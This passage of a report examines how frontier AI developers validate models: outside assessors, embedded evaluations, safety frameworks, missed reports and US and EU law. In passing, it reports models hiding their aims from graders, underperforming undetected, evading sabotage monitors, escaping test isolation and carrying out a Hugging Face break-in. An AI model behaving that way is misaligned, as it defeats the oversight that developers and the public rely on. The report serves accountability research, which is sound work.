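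Anthropic must also give the final report, without redactions, to at least 200 employees. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. They know the company well enough to notice a misleading omission, but they work for it, and the public can't tell whether their silence means agreement. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

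### Proving which model the developer tested

Even a complete record is of little use if it describes a different model from the one in service. Developers could also publish the hash that annawang proposes they file with an auditor, because it reveals nothing useful about the weights. Customers still couldn't use it to check the model, since they never see the weights. Developers often serve compressed copies of a model to save money. Each copy has its own hash, so the record would have to list every version in use and explain why the tests apply to it.

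A developer can also use a hash to prove that it set its pass criteria before testing. It first publishes the hash of a file containing the criteria and some random characters, which stop anyone from working out the criteria by hashing likely thresholds. After testing, it releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the criteria have not changed. Because only the hash was public until then, testers and models could not have seen the criteria early.

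An outsider can do a rougher check without the weights by rerunning a test on the public service with the prompts, tools and settings the developer saved. If the invented model above now solved 60 of the 100 tasks instead of 42, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance. But the outsider couldn't tell whether the developer had changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

Replays are harder when both sides have secrets. An evaluator doesn't want a developer to see its test questions, in case they end up in training, and the developer doesn't want to reveal the code that runs its model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read. Each side breaks its code into units too simple to contain trade secrets. The hidden parts may call only functions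 from an approved list, none of which can reach the network, and software checks this when a party submits its code. The hidden code can't send the questions out, so the evaluator can approve it without reading it. The enclave runs only after both sides approve, and they agree in advance who receives the result.

The pilot, which involved Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, fell short of this design in some respects. If developers can make the method work for larger models, it could show that a particular model got a particular score on a secret test, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

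### What outside testers do

Government institutes and private organisations have tested models before release for several years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the testers of its o3 model that year included the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early checkpoints as well as final launch candidates. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation", a team's tendency to find what it expects in its own work.

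The terms under which outside assessors work affect how much a reader can infer from their reports. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It then listed its access, which included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. According to a summary on the Stan Ventures blog, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and compensates assessors with money or computing power regardless of their findings. That policy is reasonable, but needing the company's approval can affect what an assessor writes even if the company never removes criticism.

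Other outsiders review evidence instead of running tests. OpenAI found that in some reinforcement learning runs, automated graders had accidentally scored models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides its aims. OpenAI argued that the mistake had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after discussions with staff at both organisations, mostly agrees. Reviews like this require fewer resources than new experiments, but a reviewer who sees only the developer's analysis may miss evidence the developer overlooked.

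Testing the finished model also misses risks that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that safety depends on whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to what it finds. An outsider can't learn either from a copy of the model.

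METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three assessments that require access to records ordinary model testers don't see. The first examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. The second evaluates whether the company's AI agents could cause serious harm without getting caught. The third estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

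Wider access also creates risks. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security company. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, but Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. Every organisation that receives a model with reduced safeguards needs containment as good as the developer's, which has itself failed more than once.

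### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

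OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the details, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set of terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
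| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of monitoring under discussion | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers inside the company, using Goodfire's own tools |

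Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI sees it first and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the complete version.

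Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will examine at least one. This is a serious limitation, since a model could begin acting harmfully on its own during internal use. The committee will see the other findings, so they could still influence OpenAI's decisions.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Under a stricter rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something,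 and how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over its employees' testimony.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It may also approach the committee directly. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final appeal goes to a body that has some distance from management but is still within OpenAI.

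OpenAI's protocols also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire is less like an auditor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

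Several researchers objected that these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees are the people who tell an assessor what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

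Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but agrees that it does not keep Altman's promise. Both points seem right, since the assessors will see far more than model testers usually do, but OpenAI still decides where they may look.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of their pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, now says that OpenAI treats the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited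 Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The public knows about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its risk reports, which is a narrower task than working inside the company. It requires a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model above the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A report counts as heavily redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides that the redactions prevent a reader from assessing its conclusions.

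Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers from having any financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic says that a reviewer should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies, because that would give the reviewer a reason to please them.

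Reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold text from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. They publish their view of the report's reasoning and of the redactions, including whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with Anthropic. Readers can therefore learn that a redacted passage is important without learning what it contains. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. On paper, this gives them more freedom than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

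The timing of external review is a weakness, because reviewers' criticism could arrive more than a month after the decision to approve the report. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

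### Doubts about independence, and the October dismissals

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that questions remained about the field's independence and the state of its science as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of dependence, but an evaluator also needs the developer's permission to see the models and can't do much of its work without it.

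Assessors also depend on the company's employees, so a dispute at OpenAI in October is relevant here. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

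The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to NPR, Korbak was the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers also said they feared that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators, and that its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

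The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both may be partly right. Somebody can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens other staff. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. OpenAI could reduce that caution by stating plainly what staff may share with assessors without asking first.

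Better access would not resolve the scientific doubts, because even those who saw the confidential evidence in METR's October assessment found it hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that the assessor tries to verify or falsify. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. An assessor might disprove that claim with records from one part of one training run, but could not confirm it without seeing the rest.

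## Does published practice match company frameworks, standards and law?

Apollo's assessors can see some of OpenAI's records, but most outsiders have to compare public documents: a company's framework of commitments, the reports it publishes with a model, and the laws that now apply to both. There are few clear breaches on record. More often, companies have published a report late, chosen a convenient reading of a vague promise, or rewritten a rule that had become awkward to follow. The law doesn't address much of this, because it mostly requires a company to publish a policy and follow it, and lets the company decide what level of safety is sufficient.

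### What the frameworks have in common

When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, it counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections at deployment | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
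| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out the model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The last row matters a great deal for validation because a low score means little unless the developer has tried seriously to elicit the model's capabilities. The five companies without this commitment include xAI and Magic, which, according to METR, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most of the others. A developer can stay under a numerical limit by testing its model badly.

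The frameworks also cover different risks. All twelve except Cohere's deal with biological or chemical weapons in some form. Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Six cover automated AI research. Google's was unusual in covering both manipulation and misalignment.

METR recorded whether a framework contains an element, not how strongly the company commits to it, so a company that "may consider" a pause could appear in the same row as one that promises a pause. Anthropic, Google and xAI have revised their frameworks since then.

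### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also tried to measure the frameworks' strength. Working at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, they scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

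A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% (the "peer ceiling").

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Protections | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceilings are more informative than the ranking. Between them, the companies have already adopted most of the governance practices the researchers want, including those on who decides and who checks, so each could copy the others. On risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

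Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they accept, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. Although every framework in METR's comparison addresses accountability, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision.

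The study's scoring criteria are open to dispute. They come from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. Companies score higher if they set explicit limits on risk, which some companies think nobody can yet set sensibly. Microsoft, for example, defends its descriptive thresholds as more flexible while risk assessment is still developing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment, and that they assess what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. A company could therefore raise its score by making promises it does not keep.

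The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their policies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for safety frameworks alone was Anthropic's B-.

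Its recommendations are more specific than its grades:

- Anthropic should restore its earlier commitment to pause and adopt numerical thresholds.
- OpenAI should stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and should assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.
- Google DeepMind should say who can halt a deployment, appoint an executive in charge of risk and set up independent audits.
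- xAI should connect its thresholds to decisions about deployment, and test for automated AI research.

Some of the index's indicators have little to do with validating a model. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the panel also considers military work. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of departing from its framework. The grades for frameworks also seem uneven. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- and DeepSeek received an F, although the institute says none of the three has published a framework.

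Both ratings favour measurable thresholds, but a measurable threshold can still be bad. In its first finished framework, xAI said it would accept a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. ailabwatch also objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

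In both ratings, Anthropic's framework is the strongest of those assessed but still leaves a lot out. Neither rating can establish whether companies followed their frameworks, because that requires looking at particular releases.

### Releases that followed the rules

Companies have sometimes done what they said they would. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security.

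Astra was a harder test because complying meant pausing parts of OpenAI's AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before done this in response to safety concerns. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's framework promised that, for a Critical model, the company would "halt further development" until it had "specified" suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI stopped many of Astra's training and testing jobs but continued those that met its strictest security requirements. This followed the framework to the letter if OpenAI only had to write down the new requirements before continuing, but not if "halt" meant stopping everything until it had built and tested the safeguards.

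The framework also requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports new rounds of automated attacks on the safeguards and a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but nobody outside the company could use them to show that the release broke the framework, because the framework does not define "sufficiently".

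### Late and missing reports

It is much easier to check whether a company published a report on time. Google promised the US government in 2023, and other governments in Seoul in 2024, that it would be open about the safety of its models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report.

According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model free of charge from 25 March, and Google published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testing at first. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that 60 British lawmakers accused the company that August of breaking its Seoul promises (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

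Google has given two explanations, and neither is a good answer to the complaint. In April, according to PauseAI, its head of product for Gemini said that it had not published a card because the release was "experimental". But a model that anyone can use poses the same risks whatever the company calls the release. In August a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But the lawmakers objected mainly to what Google had failed to publish, and tests can take place without anyone publishing the results.

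OpenAI has used a similar exception. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The same month, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", but it decides for itself which models count as frontier.

xAI's record is worse. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version (Çelebi, 2025). Nolan (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. The company later published its final framework and first model card, and it had not replied to ailabwatch's criticism of them when the ailabwatch post appeared.

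xAI's practice then improved for a time. In December 2025, the company published a new framework that it says complies with California law (xAI, 2025). The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, April 2026) reports tests under that framework for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But Forkast reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a model card or any safety benchmarks.

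### Disputes about what a framework requires

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Encode's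 general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not find the original wording ambiguous.

One weakness in OpenAI's position is that it was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI says it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it accepted a negative result from tests that it did not consider definitive. Even if its reading of the framework is correct, a company that explains an ambiguous rule only when it releases a model already knows the result when it interprets the rule.

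The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in, when several experts told Fortune that the models involved appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High (Nolan, July 2026). Nolan also reported that the rating might be defensible, because one route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have used the most severe kind.

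That defence would not settle the matter, because a model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This second route has no requirement for how severe the flaws must be, so the dispute would then be about whether the strategy was new and the target well defended. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. It later called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, so it evidently had not placed the earlier ones there.

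The Midas Project had a stronger point about the missing safeguards. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and internal use in which models had tools. In September it added that, according to its later tests, the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to its own test, would have prevented the break-in.

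### Changes to the rules

Anthropic published an unusually candid account of its own lapses in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. Anthropic identified four:

| What happened | Explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time improved elicitation | The interval became six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without clearly updating the policy | The new tasks were a better test | A new version removed the ambiguity |
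| Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in steps | It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | It began to track such gaps |
| In one area, the tests could not establish the required safety margin | Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence | The new policy noted the problem |

Anthropic said that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible for the three days. The missing elicitation is more serious because it could have made a dangerous model look safe, and Anthropic relied on its own judgment that it had not. In at least two of the four cases, Anthropic also changed the policy to suit its practice. A six-month interval may well produce better tests, but it leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed.

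OpenAI loosened its criteria in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a competitor had already released something similar. The two scales are not quite comparable, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. A model rated High with good safeguards might therefore have passed under either version. The competitor exception more clearly weakens the criteria, though OpenAI attached conditions to it.

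According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some cite their competitors' conduct. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker without a clear reason, and point out that outsiders need a record of changes to tell whether a company is learning or retreating. Anthropic keeps such a record. It shows that the company published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within about three months of version 3.0 and gives a reason for each, though readers still have to decide whether they believe those reasons.

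### What US states require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this voluntary system mandatory. As quoted by METR, it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to recognise abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The law does not set those thresholds or a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

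A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The 22-day delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a promise in 2025, and a similar delay today could also break the law. The duty only covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a very capable model trained with less computing power could be exempt. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal framework, does not depend on compute thresholds.

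A developer's duty to comply with its own framework is enforceable in principle. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million per violation, but say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have become the first test of this duty. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

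Holding companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A company can break the law by falling slightly short of a strict framework, but may comply with a loose one without any effort. The founder of the Midas Project called the bar low for this reason.

Defenders of the law see it as a way to learn, because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work and rigid ones could soon be out of date. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But the bargain depends on that checking, and the report says California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

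New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

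Audits would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could use internal records to decide whether the company had applied the safeguards it promised. But if auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they cannot fail the company because that framework is weak.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and normally send a report on each model by the time it goes on the market.

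Signatories to the code must also define criteria for acceptable risk and include safety margins. If the risk does not meet those criteria, they may not proceed. This is the closest current law comes to requiring a given level of safety, but the developer still proposes the level. The AI Office can object, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of the Act.

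In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also says it will document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Both are good practices, and such documentation would have improved many published system cards.

OpenAI's framework has some gaps when compared with the text of the code. Under the code, each systemic risk should have measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but gives no tiers for it. Its upper two tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats, although the category includes nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

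The highest cybersecurity tier in the May framework uses the same definition as Critical, which Astra met in September. Astra has therefore reached every cyber tier on the public scale, which has no higher tier to mark a further increase in danger. The published document is only a summary, so the version that the AI Office receives may be more complete. OpenAI has also been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and adding a higher level would be sensible.

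### What standards bodies ask for

OpenAI says its approach also draws on two general standards. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance.

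An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Neither standard contains a test that a frontier model has to pass.

### Comparison with aircraft, reactors and medicines

In all three industries, the maker also does most of the testing. An aircraft manufacturer flies its own prototypes, and a drug company pays for its own clinical trials. The difference is in who sets the criteria and who makes the decision. Aviation regulators write the safety standards and must certify a new type of aircraft before any airline may carry passengers on it. A nuclear operator needs a licence. A drug company normally has to specify the main outcome of a trial in advance, and a medicines agency then examines the data and decides whether the drug may go on sale.

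Outside approval does not guarantee safety. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator of frontier AI would also be tempted to delegate to the companies it regulates, since most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

These industries also have much better data on failures. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. A drug trial compares hundreds or thousands of patients with a control group. Serious reactor accidents are rare, but engineers know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine those rates to estimate the accident risk for the whole plant.

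Much of the gap in governance reflects immaturity, but some of it is a choice. A company could appoint an executive in charge of risk, commission internal audits and fix its pass criteria before testing without any new science. The peer ceiling of 75% for governance shows that most of the governance practices in question are already in use at one company or another. Governments could also set an acceptable level of risk before anyone can measure compliance precisely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, almost thirty years after the country's first commercial nuclear plant opened. Under these goals, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face.

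Other differences come from the models themselves, as OpenAI argues when it doubts that safety cases for AI can yet match those for aviation. That is partly an excuse, since the company chooses how fast to make its models more capable, but the difficulty is real. Unlike a valve or a drug, a model can behave better when it recognises a test, and a better prompt can bring out new abilities. Attackers also look for whatever the tests missed, and nobody can recall published weights.

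Failure data is scarce partly because the field is young and partly because models change quickly. Mandatory incident reports will help, as they did in aviation, and companies could share near misses now. But incident records go out of date when developers replace their models every few months. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned gradually from accidents, which AI developers may not be able to do if a first accident is global or irreversible. For the worst harms, it would therefore be a mistake to wait for the field to mature in the usual way.

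### Promise, practice and law

| Point | What companies promise in their frameworks | What they have done in public | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass criteria | Nine of twelve define capability thresholds | Thresholds often rest on words such as "meaningful" or "severe" | EU code: measurable tiers and acceptance criteria, which the developer proposes. California: a description of the thresholds |
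| Elicitation | Seven of twelve commit to drawing out full abilities | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests lacked basic techniques | EU code: state-of-the-art elicitation. California: no set method |
| Stopping | Eight of twelve give conditions for halting development | OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, but four leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause | EU code: do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria. California: comply with the framework |
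| Report at release | OpenAI promises its findings with each frontier model | Usually on time, but Google's came 22 days late for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI published none with Grok 4 | EU code: a report to the AI Office. California: a public report by the time of release |
| Outside checks | All twelve mention accountability, but few give details of independent audit | Outside testers work on terms that the companies largely set | EU code: independent evaluators in many cases. Illinois: annual audits from 2028 |
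| Changes to the policy | All twelve say how they will update it | Frequent revisions, which Anthropic logs with reasons | California: publish material changes and justify them within 30 days |
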